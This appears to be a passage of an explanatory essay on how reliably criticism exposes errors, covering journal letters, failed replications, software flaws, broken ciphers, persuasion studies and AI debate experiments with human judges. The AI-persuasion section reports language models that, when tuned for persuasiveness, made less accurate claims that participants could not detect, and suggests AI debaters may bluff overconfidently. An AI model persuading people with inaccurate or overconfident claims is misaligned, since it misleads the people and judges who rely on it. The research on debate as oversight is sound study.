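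*The Lancet* published 16 of the team's 20 letters, mostly with replies from the researchers. The *BMJ* put all of its letters online. *Annals of Internal Medicine* accepted them only as online comments, which readers needed an account to see, and its editors published an unsigned 850-word critique of the project. According to the team's companion paper, *COMPare: Qualitative analysis of researchers' responses*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all the initial letters. The same critics made the same kind of complaint to each journal, so most of the variation must be in *p*, the chance that a criticism gets published. Readers who saw no complaint about outcomes in *JAMA* therefore learned very little about whether its trials had switched them.

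### How authors answer their critics

The criticized authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques that Hardwicke and colleagues collected. In 41 of these replies, they said their core claims were unchanged. Only four replies contained new analyses, and two contained new data. Two of the 58 critiques led to a published correction.

The critics may often have been wrong, and Hardwicke and colleagues did not judge who was right. But when authors nearly always say that their conclusions stand, readers learn as little from them as from opponents who call every study "debunked".

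The COMPare team judged that most of the replies in *The Lancet* misunderstood what correct reporting of outcomes requires, and that researchers commonly resorted to personal attacks, distraction and denial. The team was a party to the dispute, so its judgment needs some caution. Still, an outsider can check this sort of complaint more easily than most, by comparing two lists of outcomes. *The Lancet* could have helped its readers more with this, but it published only two of the team's several answers to the replies, and its editors never gave a view.

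Gøtzsche and colleagues (2010) studied 350 research papers in the *BMJ*, which let readers post responses online. Between October 2005 and September 2007, 105 of the papers (30%) drew a substantive criticism, meaning one that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. That is far above the later survey's 1.9% overall and 13% for clinical medicine. The studies counted different things, but the ease of posting responses online probably explains part of the gap. *What do letters to the editor publish about randomized controlled trials?* reports that only 19% of the substantive criticisms appeared in the printed journal.

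The authors answered 47 of the 105 criticisms. Two editors rated how serious each criticism was, and authors were no more likely to answer the serious ones than the less serious ones. The editors and the original critics then rated how well each reply dealt with the criticism. The critics' ratings averaged 2.3 and the editors' averaged 1.4, where a higher score meant a less adequate reply.

Critics have a motive to find replies inadequate, and editors have a motive to think the papers they published have survived. But both groups understood the subject far better than a typical reader, and they still disagreed about whether the replies answered the criticism. Judging whether a reply answers a criticism is the step the councillor finds hardest in the thread about speed cameras.

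### Citations after a rebuttal or a failed replication

Even published criticism may have little effect on later research. Jeannette Banobi and colleagues at the University of Washington examined seven widely cited fisheries papers that other researchers had rebutted. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), later papers cited the seven originals 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals 323 times. The originals averaged 17 times as many citations a year as the rebuttals. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011) notes that all seven had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, both prominent journals.

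Seven papers are a small sample, and a rebuttal can be wrong. Readers who can't assess the rebuttals can learn more from a paper that both opponents sign, and one fisheries dispute led to such a paper. In 2006 Boris Worm and colleagues projected that every kind of seafood then fished would collapse by 2048. Ten rebuttals followed, three of them by Ray Hilborn. Worm and Hilborn later met on a radio programme and began working together, and in 2009 they published a joint analysis that found fishing pressure had eased in several regions.

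Failed replications, in which other researchers repeat an experiment and don't find the original effect, offer a larger sample. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations of 80 papers tested by three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The gap was about 16 citations a year, and it did not change significantly after the failures became public. In a sample of later papers that cited the failed findings, only 12% mentioned the failure.

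Experts had often doubted these results, but an outsider looking for published criticism would not have found those doubts. Before the replications, researchers in the field bet on which findings would hold up, and the prices they set predicted the outcomes well. The papers they thought least likely to replicate were also cited more. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to results they find interesting, though their data can't show whether this is the cause.

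Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found a more hopeful result. They took 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations with the number predicted from its earlier trend. After the failure, citations were 20.8 a year instead of the predicted 24.1, a drop of 14%, and the effect grew with time. This design avoids comparing papers that replicated with papers that didn't, which may differ in many other ways. But something else, such as other critical research on the same topic, could have caused the decline.

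The two results are compatible. Most of the citations remain after a 14% drop, and a change of that size could go undetected when two groups of papers differ by 16 citations a year. Citations are only a rough measure of *r*, because researchers may cite a finding without relying on it, and one failed replication does not prove that an effect is absent. But readers who rely on the later literature would struggle to tell which findings had failed, so for them many of those findings have survived.

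### Flaws in public code

Open-source software is a strong test of whether public exposure reveals errors, because anyone can read the code and attackers can profit from its flaws. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond made the often-quoted claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. A computer can check that a connection is still open by sending a short message and asking for it back. The sender states the message's length, and OpenSSL did not check that it was correct. An attacker could send one letter, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the letter followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

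The faulty version of OpenSSL came out in March 2012, and the public learned of the flaw in April 2014. The flaw was a missing length check, a familiar mistake that a competent reader could have understood at once, so the weak step was probably *a*, the chance that such a person looks closely. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer, although companies worldwide depended on it. A researcher at Google and a team at the Finnish firm Codenomicon eventually found the flaw independently at about the same time.

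The PHP flaws of October 2026 lasted longer, even though people had seen them. PHP is a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The more serious of the two arose when a request used up its memory allowance at the wrong moment. PHP could then leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid, which let an attacker run their own code on the server without logging in.

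Calif's *php2shell*, an account by one of the security firms that reported the flaws, traces the problem to a 2020 bug report. A user had noticed that certain long variables could exhaust memory and leave temporary files behind. The report seemed harmless and received little attention. The flaw had therefore been in public code for at least six years when PHP fixed it.

In 2024, PHP had its first external security audit in years. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer fixing one of the audit's findings came across the first signs of the memory problem. The security team thought an attack might be possible but had no concrete way to carry one out. Every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, and the team made decisions by consensus. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months.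 The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

In terms of the detection-rate formula, people had looked and had found the flaw, but they had not recognised how much it mattered. They were also, in effect, treating the code as safe until critics proved otherwise. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how the problem first drew serious attention after an outside review.

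Calif began that review on 30 July 2026, as part of an OpenAI programme for auditing widely used software. It didn't expect to find anything critical, because others had already examined PHP extensively with AI tools. The Foundation had arranged a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. But a Calif researcher looked into a related flaw that Stefan Esser had discovered in 2004, and within days the firm had found a way to attack PHP. On 11 August it reported an attack that worked unconditionally. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another line of attack on 24 August.

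Heartbleed and the PHP flaw each went unexposed for years, then came to light twice at almost the same time. If critics found flaws at a steady rate, such coincidences would be rare. More likely, new tools or a new question suddenly made these flaws easier to find. A program may therefore survive ten years of one kind of scrutiny and fail in the first week of another, and the ten years give little warning of this.

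In *The wrong crash*, Bergmann (2026) explains how the two known flaws led him to a third. He turned what they had in common into a rule that a program can check: once a request is over, nothing that outlasts it may still point into its memory. Two weeks after the October fix, he was running a test to confirm a bug he already knew about when PHP crashed in an unexpected place. The check identified the variable responsible, in the part of PHP that handles time zones. The new flaw was rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and PHP released a fix on 19 November. Four days later Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another related flaw.

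More criticism also means more false alarms. Between July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. The Foundation attributes the growth in reports to AI-assisted research. If a small team has to sort reports by hand, extra critics can raise *a* and *d* but also make the team slower to recognise the ones that matter.

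### A cipher that invited attack

Cryptographers publish their designs and ask other experts to break them, so *a* should be high. SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over an open connection. Its underlying design dated from 2011, and in 2017 it entered a contest run by NIST, the US standards institute, to choose encryption that would resist quantum computers. Microsoft offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a small version.

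In July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a further round of study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. Their program recovered the key for the smallest version of SIKE meant for real use in about an hour, on a single core of an ordinary processor.

The attack on SIKE relied on a theorem about curves and surfaces that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, fourteen years before the design existed. Few cryptographers knew that area of mathematics, so SIKE's many capable critics shared the same gap in their knowledge.

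A partial warning came in 2017, when Christophe Petit showed that extra information the scheme made public could help an attacker against altered versions of it. His method did not work on the standard version, so people could reasonably think the scheme had passed a test. Castryck and Decru later used the same extra information to break the standard version.

### Two hypotheses about how fast computers can be

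In mathematics and theoretical computer science, people can come to accept a statement they know is unproven because many people have failed to refute it. One example was the 3SUM hypothesis, which concerned the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A simple method takes a number of steps proportional to *n*², and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent 2 by any fixed amount. A similar hypothesis, with an exponent of 3, concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

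Researchers tried for decades to find substantially faster algorithms for two problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP). Their failure seemed strong enough evidence of hardness that other researchers built on it, showing that many other problems must be hard if these two were. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted the hypotheses that 3SUM requires essentially quadratic time and APSP essentially cubic time, lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

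For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by about 1%, ignoring any fixed overhead in the new method. The decades of failure may therefore have been fair evidence for a weaker claim, that no easily found method is much faster. They were poor evidence for the hypothesis as stated, which ruled out any reduction in the exponent, however small. In Mayo's terms, the search had tested severely for large improvements but hardly at all for tiny ones.

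Dawid and colleagues warn that a search may fail because the problem is too hard for the people searching. The case also fits this warning, because a new kind of searcher found the answer.

Some mathematical errors come to light much faster. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. A sign error is in one place, so once someone points it out, any specialist can check whether it is real. The manuscripts were also getting a lot of attention that week. One day was too short for anyone to have checked the rest, so three out of 722 is not an error rate for the collection.

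Even a clear error in a proof that gets attention can go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which one of its steps fails. The theorem was true, so nobody could have exposed the error by finding a map that needed five colours. An error in an argument for a true conclusion can easily last a long time, because nothing goes wrong when people rely on the conclusion.

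### Claims that have stood up to organised attack

Other designs have held up much better than SIKE. DES, the encryption standard that the US government adopted in 1977, had keys of only 56 bits. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman pointed out its main weakness that year, which was that a special-purpose machine could try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built one that found a key in less than three days. After twenty years of attacking the rest of the design, cryptographers had still found no practical method better than trying every key.

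Its successor, AES, was chosen in an open contest in which rival teams of cryptographers attacked each other's designs. With a 128-bit key, it scrambles the data in ten repeated rounds. Attackers practise on versions with fewer rounds, so people can see how close they are to breaking the full cipher. In 2011 Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published an attack on all ten rounds, but it was only about four times faster than trying every key and is still far beyond the reach of any computer.

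A history like this is better evidence than the bare fact that nobody has broken the cipher. Observers know who attacked it and with which methods, and they would probably have noticed a gradual weakening. Designs like AES also use fairly simple operations that many cryptographers understand, whereas SIKE depended on a specialised branch of mathematics. An unfamiliar kind of attack could still succeed, but both points make that less likely.

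In a computer-checked proof, a computer verifies every step, so confidence doesn't depend on reviewers failing to find an error. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write out every step in a form that a computer could verify.

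The referees had checked the proof as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably expect, but they still could not bring *d* close to 1. The checking program examined every logical step, so confidence in the proof no longer depends on readers noticing any gaps. As with proofs in Lean, people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

### The missing denominator

Heartbleed lasted two years, the PHP flaw at least six, and the design behind SIKE eleven. We can't average such figures to work out how long a claim must stand before it is probably safe, because the average would cover only errors that somebody eventually found. It would leave out the longest-lived errors, which nobody has found yet. It would also leave out most of the shortest-lived ones, because a bug that someone fixes the same afternoon rarely makes the news.

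For the same reason, no collection of exposed errors can show what share of surviving claims are wrong. Two fields could each have produced 1,000 claims and exposed 20 of them as false. If the first field had 20 false claims in total and the second had 500, then all 980 surviving claims in the first are correct, while 480 of the 980 in the second are false. The public record of exposed errors is the same in both. An example such as SIKE proves that a claim can survive expert attack and still be wrong, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

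To estimate what share of errors has gone unnoticed, someone has to examine claims that nobody has shown to be wrong. One way is to have two teams search the same material separately. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team has caught half of the first team's errors. If it has also caught half of all errors, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, so about 5 remain. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If they share a blind spot, their lists overlap more, and the estimate of how many errors remain may be too low.

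A more direct way is to pick published claims by a fixed rule and test them again, whether or not anyone has criticised them. The replication projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used did this. In psychology, 39% of the repeated experiments gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. In economics, 61% of 18 studies replicated, as did 62% of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*. A true finding can fail to replicate, so the failure rates are not exactly the error rates. These rates also cover only peer-reviewed experiments from a few leading journals.

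## Experiments and public contests on who persuades an audience

When the poster in the speed-camera thread wrote that the appendix answered both objections, the councillor had no way to check. Experimenters can measure how much such a claim sways people because they control who sees it and know whether it is true.

### Declaring a claim refuted

In *The effectiveness of short-format refutational fact-checks*, Ecker and colleagues (2020) showed participants false claims followed by either a label that only called them false or a refutation of up to 140 characters that explained why they were false. The label alone reduced belief in the claims. The explanation reduced belief further at only one of the two delays tested.

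Those labels were correct. *Fake Claims of Fake News* (Freeze et al., 2021) also tested incorrect ones. People who were warned that an accurate news story was misleading found it less credible and discarded some of the true information in it. Announcing that a claim is misleading can therefore lower belief in it even when nobody has refuted it. In both studies the announcement came from an apparently neutral source, and readers would probably give less weight to a poster defending their own analysis.

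Commentary can also change who people think won an argument, even when they have watched it in full. Kim Fridkin and colleagues at Arizona State University showed people the third debate between George W. Bush and John Kerry in the 2004 presidential election. One group saw only the debate, another also watched 20 minutes of commentary on NBC, and a third had 20 minutes to read commentary on CNN's website. According to Washington Monthly, people who saw only the debate and those who read CNN tended to think Kerry had won, while those who watched NBC tended to think Bush had won.

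Something similar may have happened after the first debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale in 1984. According to Nieman Watchdog, ABC's poll immediately afterwards put Mondale ahead by only 39% to 38%, and television commentary then changed people's opinions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because there was no comparable group of viewers who didn't see the commentary.

An advocate who knows of an objection can try to refute it, mention it without answering it, or ignore it. In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the experiments on this choice. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports his finding that messages that tried to refute opposing arguments were more persuasive than messages that ignored them, with an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. If half of all readers were persuaded, that correlation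 would mean about 54% of those who read a refutation were persuaded, compared with 46% of those who read a message that ignored the opposing arguments. Messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were slightly less persuasive than messages that ignored them (an average correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies).

An advocate who can't answer an objection therefore tends to lose a little persuasiveness by admitting it, and may gain a little by claiming to have an answer. In these experiments, any attempt to refute an objection counted as a refutation, and no opponent was there to point out when an attempt failed.

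Readers do respond to reasons. In another 18 studies, messages were more persuasive when they spelled out their supporting arguments more fully, with a correlation of 0.14. Readers who think harder about a message also distinguish more sharply between good and bad arguments. But the bad arguments in these experiments have obvious faults, such as weak evidence or trivial consequences. Reading more closely would not have helped the councillor discover that the appendix used the wrong years.

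These average effects are small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices and concluded that persuaders can't count on any of these choices. A claimed refutation may fail with a particular audience even if it helps on average.

### Confidence as a cue

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) asked participants to choose between two imaginary financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the one whose estimates were more extreme, even though that adviser was overconfident.

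Exposing an error can reverse the advantage of confidence. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge witnesses who turned out to be wrong about something. The error damaged witnesses' credibility more if they had been confident about it, and afterwards a less confident witness could seem more credible than a more confident one. In a 2008 follow-up, participants chose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. The results suggested that people care about calibration, meaning how well a witness's confidence matches their accuracy. When people know nothing about the witness's accuracy, they rely on confidence alone.

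Whether a speaker gains by bluffing therefore depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose a speaker who sounds certain about a wrong claim gains 10 points of credibility if nobody exposes the error and loses 40 if somebody does. Bluffing raises the speaker's credibility on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. In the earlier worked example, casual scrutiny exposes only 6% of wrong claims, while intensive scrutiny exposes 77%.

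The way people express overconfidence also affects how an audience judges them. Tenney and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared people who expressed confidence in words with people who expressed it through their manner. At first, both made a better impression than cautious people. Once participants learned how everyone had performed, they thought worse of those who had been overconfident in words, but still preferred those who had been overconfident in manner to the cautious ones. The exception was when the manner was clearly tied to a specific claim that could be proved false.

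Someone who posts "The appendix answers both points" could lose some credibility if that is false, because the claim is specific. "My critics haven't understood the paper" is a safer reply because it is harder to disprove. AI debaters may use similar tactics, since they are often overconfident too.

### Short objections and long answers

It usually takes longer to answer an objection than to make one. In 2013 the programmer Alberto Brandolini quipped that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much effort as producing it, a remark now known as Brandolini's law.

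A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, asked in one sentence what to make of a study that had found the virus that causes COVID-19 in Brazilian wastewater from November 2019. Alexander's answer, in a post about the virus's origin called *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, took several paragraphs. Early in the pandemic, infections doubled about every three and a half days. If the virus had been spreading in Brazil from late November, infections would have doubled about 30 times before the country's first recognised transmission in March, enough to infect everyone there. Any outbreak in November must therefore have died out, which is plausible only if very few people were infected, and a wastewater sample would then have been unlikely to detect it. Contamination was a more likely explanation, especially since the sample contained mutations that the virus acquired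 later.

Another commenter posted a list of sixteen arguments three times on Alexander's blog, four times on two other sites, and about a dozen times on Twitter. Alexander replied to the arguments one by one. The commenter could repost the list in seconds, but each new audience would also need to see Alexander's replies.

If an objection takes one minute to write and twenty to answer, an hour of writing objections creates twenty hours of work for the defender. Even the defender of a correct claim will then leave many objections unanswered, and readers can't tell which ones were skipped only for lack of time. An unanswered objection is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than it looks.

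The same difference in effort can protect a wrong claim. The poster could say in a few words that the appendix answers both points, but a critic might need a week with the crash records to show that it doesn't. This gives an advantage to whichever side is more willing to make quick assertions. Money can add to the problem. Peter Miller, who argued one side of the COVID debate described below, said that some people get rich by spreading falsehoods, whereas debunking them almost never pays.

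How easily a correct answer convinces people depends a great deal on the subject. To show that 91 is not prime, a critic needs only to write that it is 7 × 13, and anyone who can multiply will be convinced.

### When the right answer can be demonstrated

Psychologists have studied this with a puzzle devised by Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

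Moshman and Geil (1998) gave a version of the puzzle to 32 individuals and to 20 groups of five or six students. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. If each student had a 9% chance of knowing the answer beforehand, only about 40% of groups would have contained someone who knew it. Many groups must therefore have worked the answer out together.

*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested whether groups do well on reasoning problems because a confident member imposes an answer. Participants read written arguments against their own answers that gave no indication of how confident the writer was. Many people with a wrong answer switched to the right one, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. The least confident participants were no more likely to change their minds than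 the most confident. In group discussions, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident.

Argument clearly favoured the truth in these experiments. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, explain when to expect this. They call an answer demonstrable if four conditions hold:

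- The group agrees on a system of ideas for solving the problem, such as arithmetic.
- It has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
- Members who don't know the answer can recognise it when someone proposes it.
- A member who knows the answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

In experiments where groups solved mathematical problems, one member with the right answer was usually enough for the group to adopt it. The researchers proposed that the harder it is to show that an answer is correct, the more supporters it needs. On matters of judgement, such as which of two paintings is better, the majority tends to decide.

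The speed-camera thread fails at least two of the conditions, since it doesn't contain the crash records and the councillor could not recognise a correct analysis if someone posted one. The abc dispute fails the third condition for nearly everyone, arguably including the specialists. AI debate is meant to satisfy that condition by narrowing a large question to a step the judge can recognise as right or wrong.

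### AI persuaders against expert humans

Answers to political questions are much harder to prove correct than the answer to Wason's puzzle. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to win support for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

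The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems did better even though the debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, compared with control | Advantage of AI over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
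| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters began to make more factual claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. An unrestricted AI system wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters.

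The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This correlation doesn't prove that extra claims cause persuasion, because length, speed and number of claims all changed together. More claims might persuade because each adds a little, because at least one is more likely to suit the listener, or because a long list looks like a strong case.

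Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as those who heard more accurate ones. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so confident wording did not explain their success.

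An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what happens when developers try to make AI systems more persuasive. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. In one method, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9.

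Instructing models to supply facts and evidence also made them more persuasive. The average change was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate. The researchers had not asked for falsehoods, but replies were selected for persuasiveness without regard to accuracy.

In both projects, one persuader argued for an assigned position and nobody argued against it, which resembles consultancy more than debate. An opponent could have pointed out some of the false claims, but would have faced the difference in effort described above, having to check 37 claims in one conversation. Under the debate rule in the 2018 proposal, though, exposing one false claim could be enough to win. These experiments can't show how well an opponent would have protected the participants.

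The effects also faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the change from AI persuasion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the change from human persuasion was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, people gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when AI tried to persuade them than when professional fundraisers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

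Persuasion is harder outside the laboratory. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that the difficult part is getting people's attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no sign of large effects in the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% replied. The paper also notes that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls predicted. Many other things affect an election, however, so the reply rate is better evidence than the election result.

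A judge of debates between AI systems would have less of this protection, because the job is to read the arguments closely. In that respect, the judge is more like a paid participant in these experiments than a voter who ignores a text message.

### The Munk debate on AI risk

Public debates often let the audience decide who won. In June 2023 the Munk Debates in Toronto held one on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained support won.

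Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed that AI poses an existential threat, and 92% said they might change their minds. Von Wendt (2023) initially reported in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that agreement had fallen to 61%. The organisers later corrected this to 64%, which still made LeCun and Mitchell the winners. But the voting system had failed at the end of the debate, so the second vote was held by email, and nobody outside the organising team knew how many people had answered.

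The figures could have moved this much even if nobody had changed their mind. If 60% of those who agreed and 68% of those who disagreed answered the email, the share agreeing would fall from 67% to 64%. The scoring rule also favours the side that starts with less support, because it has more people to win over. If one person in ten on each side switched, the share agreeing would again fall from 67% to 64%, although each side had persuaded the same proportion of its opponents.

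Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thought their opponents' arguments were far weaker but might have sounded more familiar to the audience. A reader who had also watched the debate replied that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points. The vote can't show which of them was right, since it measures only what the audience believed.

### The Rootclaim debate on the origin of COVID-19

A debate over the origin of COVID-19 had more favourable conditions, with expert judges, plenty of time and money at stake. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, had founded Rootclaim, a project that tries to settle disputed questions by assigning probabilities to each piece of evidence. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer who studied the subject in his own time, accepted the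 bet and argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at a market in the city.

Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes three sessions, each with 90-minute presentations from both sides followed by three hours of questions. The two men agreed on two judges, one trained in bacteriology and immunology and the other an applied mathematician who had modelled viruses. Each judge spent about 100 hours on the case and received $5,000. Both decided for Miller and explained why in written verdicts of about 10,000 and 30,000 words.

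As with a jury, the judges' agreement is weaker evidence if the same thing could have misled them both. Suppose each had an 80% chance of picking the right side. Their agreement would then raise the probability of an animal origin from 50% to 94% if their errors were independent, but only to 80% if they always erred together. Miller's skill could have misled both judges. He remembered details of every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge, and Wilf admitted in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world.

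Viewers may have distinguished winning the debate from being right. A prediction market on who would win began at about 70% for Wilf's side and moved towards Miller as the videos came out. A separate market on whether the virus came from a laboratory fell only from about 70% to 60%. Many people in the second market may not have watched the debate, so the comparison is only suggestive. A group of skilled forecasters put an animal origin at 75%, but the debate was one of their sources, so their estimate was not fully independent of it.

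Wilf did not change his mind. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had published an updated analysis that gave a laboratory leak an even higher probability than before. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, said the judges had averaged two sets of numbers that were not comparable. His side had avoided extreme figures to allow for errors in its own reasoning, and he thought Miller had not.

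For example, Miller put the chance that a laboratory outbreak would first appear at the market at 1 in 10,000. Wilf's side said an unusual feature of the virus's genes multiplied the odds of a laboratory origin by only 20, though he said he could have argued for a million. A judge who accepted both figures, and assumed that under Miller's theory the outbreak was certain to appear first at the market, would favor Miller by 500 to 1 on these two points. The general worry is reasonable, because a judge who can't assess the numbers may give more weight to whoever states the more extreme ones.

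This may not have decided the debate, since both judges said they relied mainly on other reasoning, and one doubted that such a calculation was appropriate. Alexander, who held the stakes for a $1,000 fee, moved from about 50% to 90% for an animal origin and thought that much of Wilf's evidence had failed under questioning. Wilf replied again in *COVID origins debate* (2024), complaining that Alexander seemed not to have had enough time to understand Rootclaim's analysis.

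Other attempts to quantify the evidence were little help. Alexander collected six, including those of both debaters and both judges, which differed by 23 orders of magnitude. Without Miller's, which Alexander later accepted was entirely a joke, they still differed by about seven orders of magnitude. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, expressed general doubts about applying Bayesian methods to the question, but its writer had not examined the analyses because he or she found their biology too intimidating.

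Wilf offered to debate Miller again, in writing and with more chances to learn what the judges were thinking. Miller declined. Alexander suggested that Wilf instead train five people in Rootclaim's method and see whether they independently reached the same answers to hard questions. That would at least show whether the method gives consistent results.

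## Debate experiments with human judges

The Rootclaim debate was a single contest over a question that people still dispute, so it can't show how often the right side wins. To measure that, experimenters hold many debates on questions they can already answer and count how often a judge who doesn't know the answer picks the right side.

In early experiments in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates on hard questions about a text, first with one turn per side and then with two. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, these short debates did not make judges more accurate. One or two turns leave little time to expose a false argument.

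### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Later experiments allowed more turns and used a *hidden-text setting*, in which the debaters can read a source but the judge sees only what they quote from it. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, researchers at New York University used questions on science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. Readers with unlimited time had answered the questions correctly, while most readers given 45 seconds had got them wrong. Nineteen people, mostly from the university's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. A judge could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but lost points for each extra round.

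Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the project. Debates also averaged 2.7 rounds, while consultancies averaged 4.0. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story on average, so the judges were not just reading the story in pieces.

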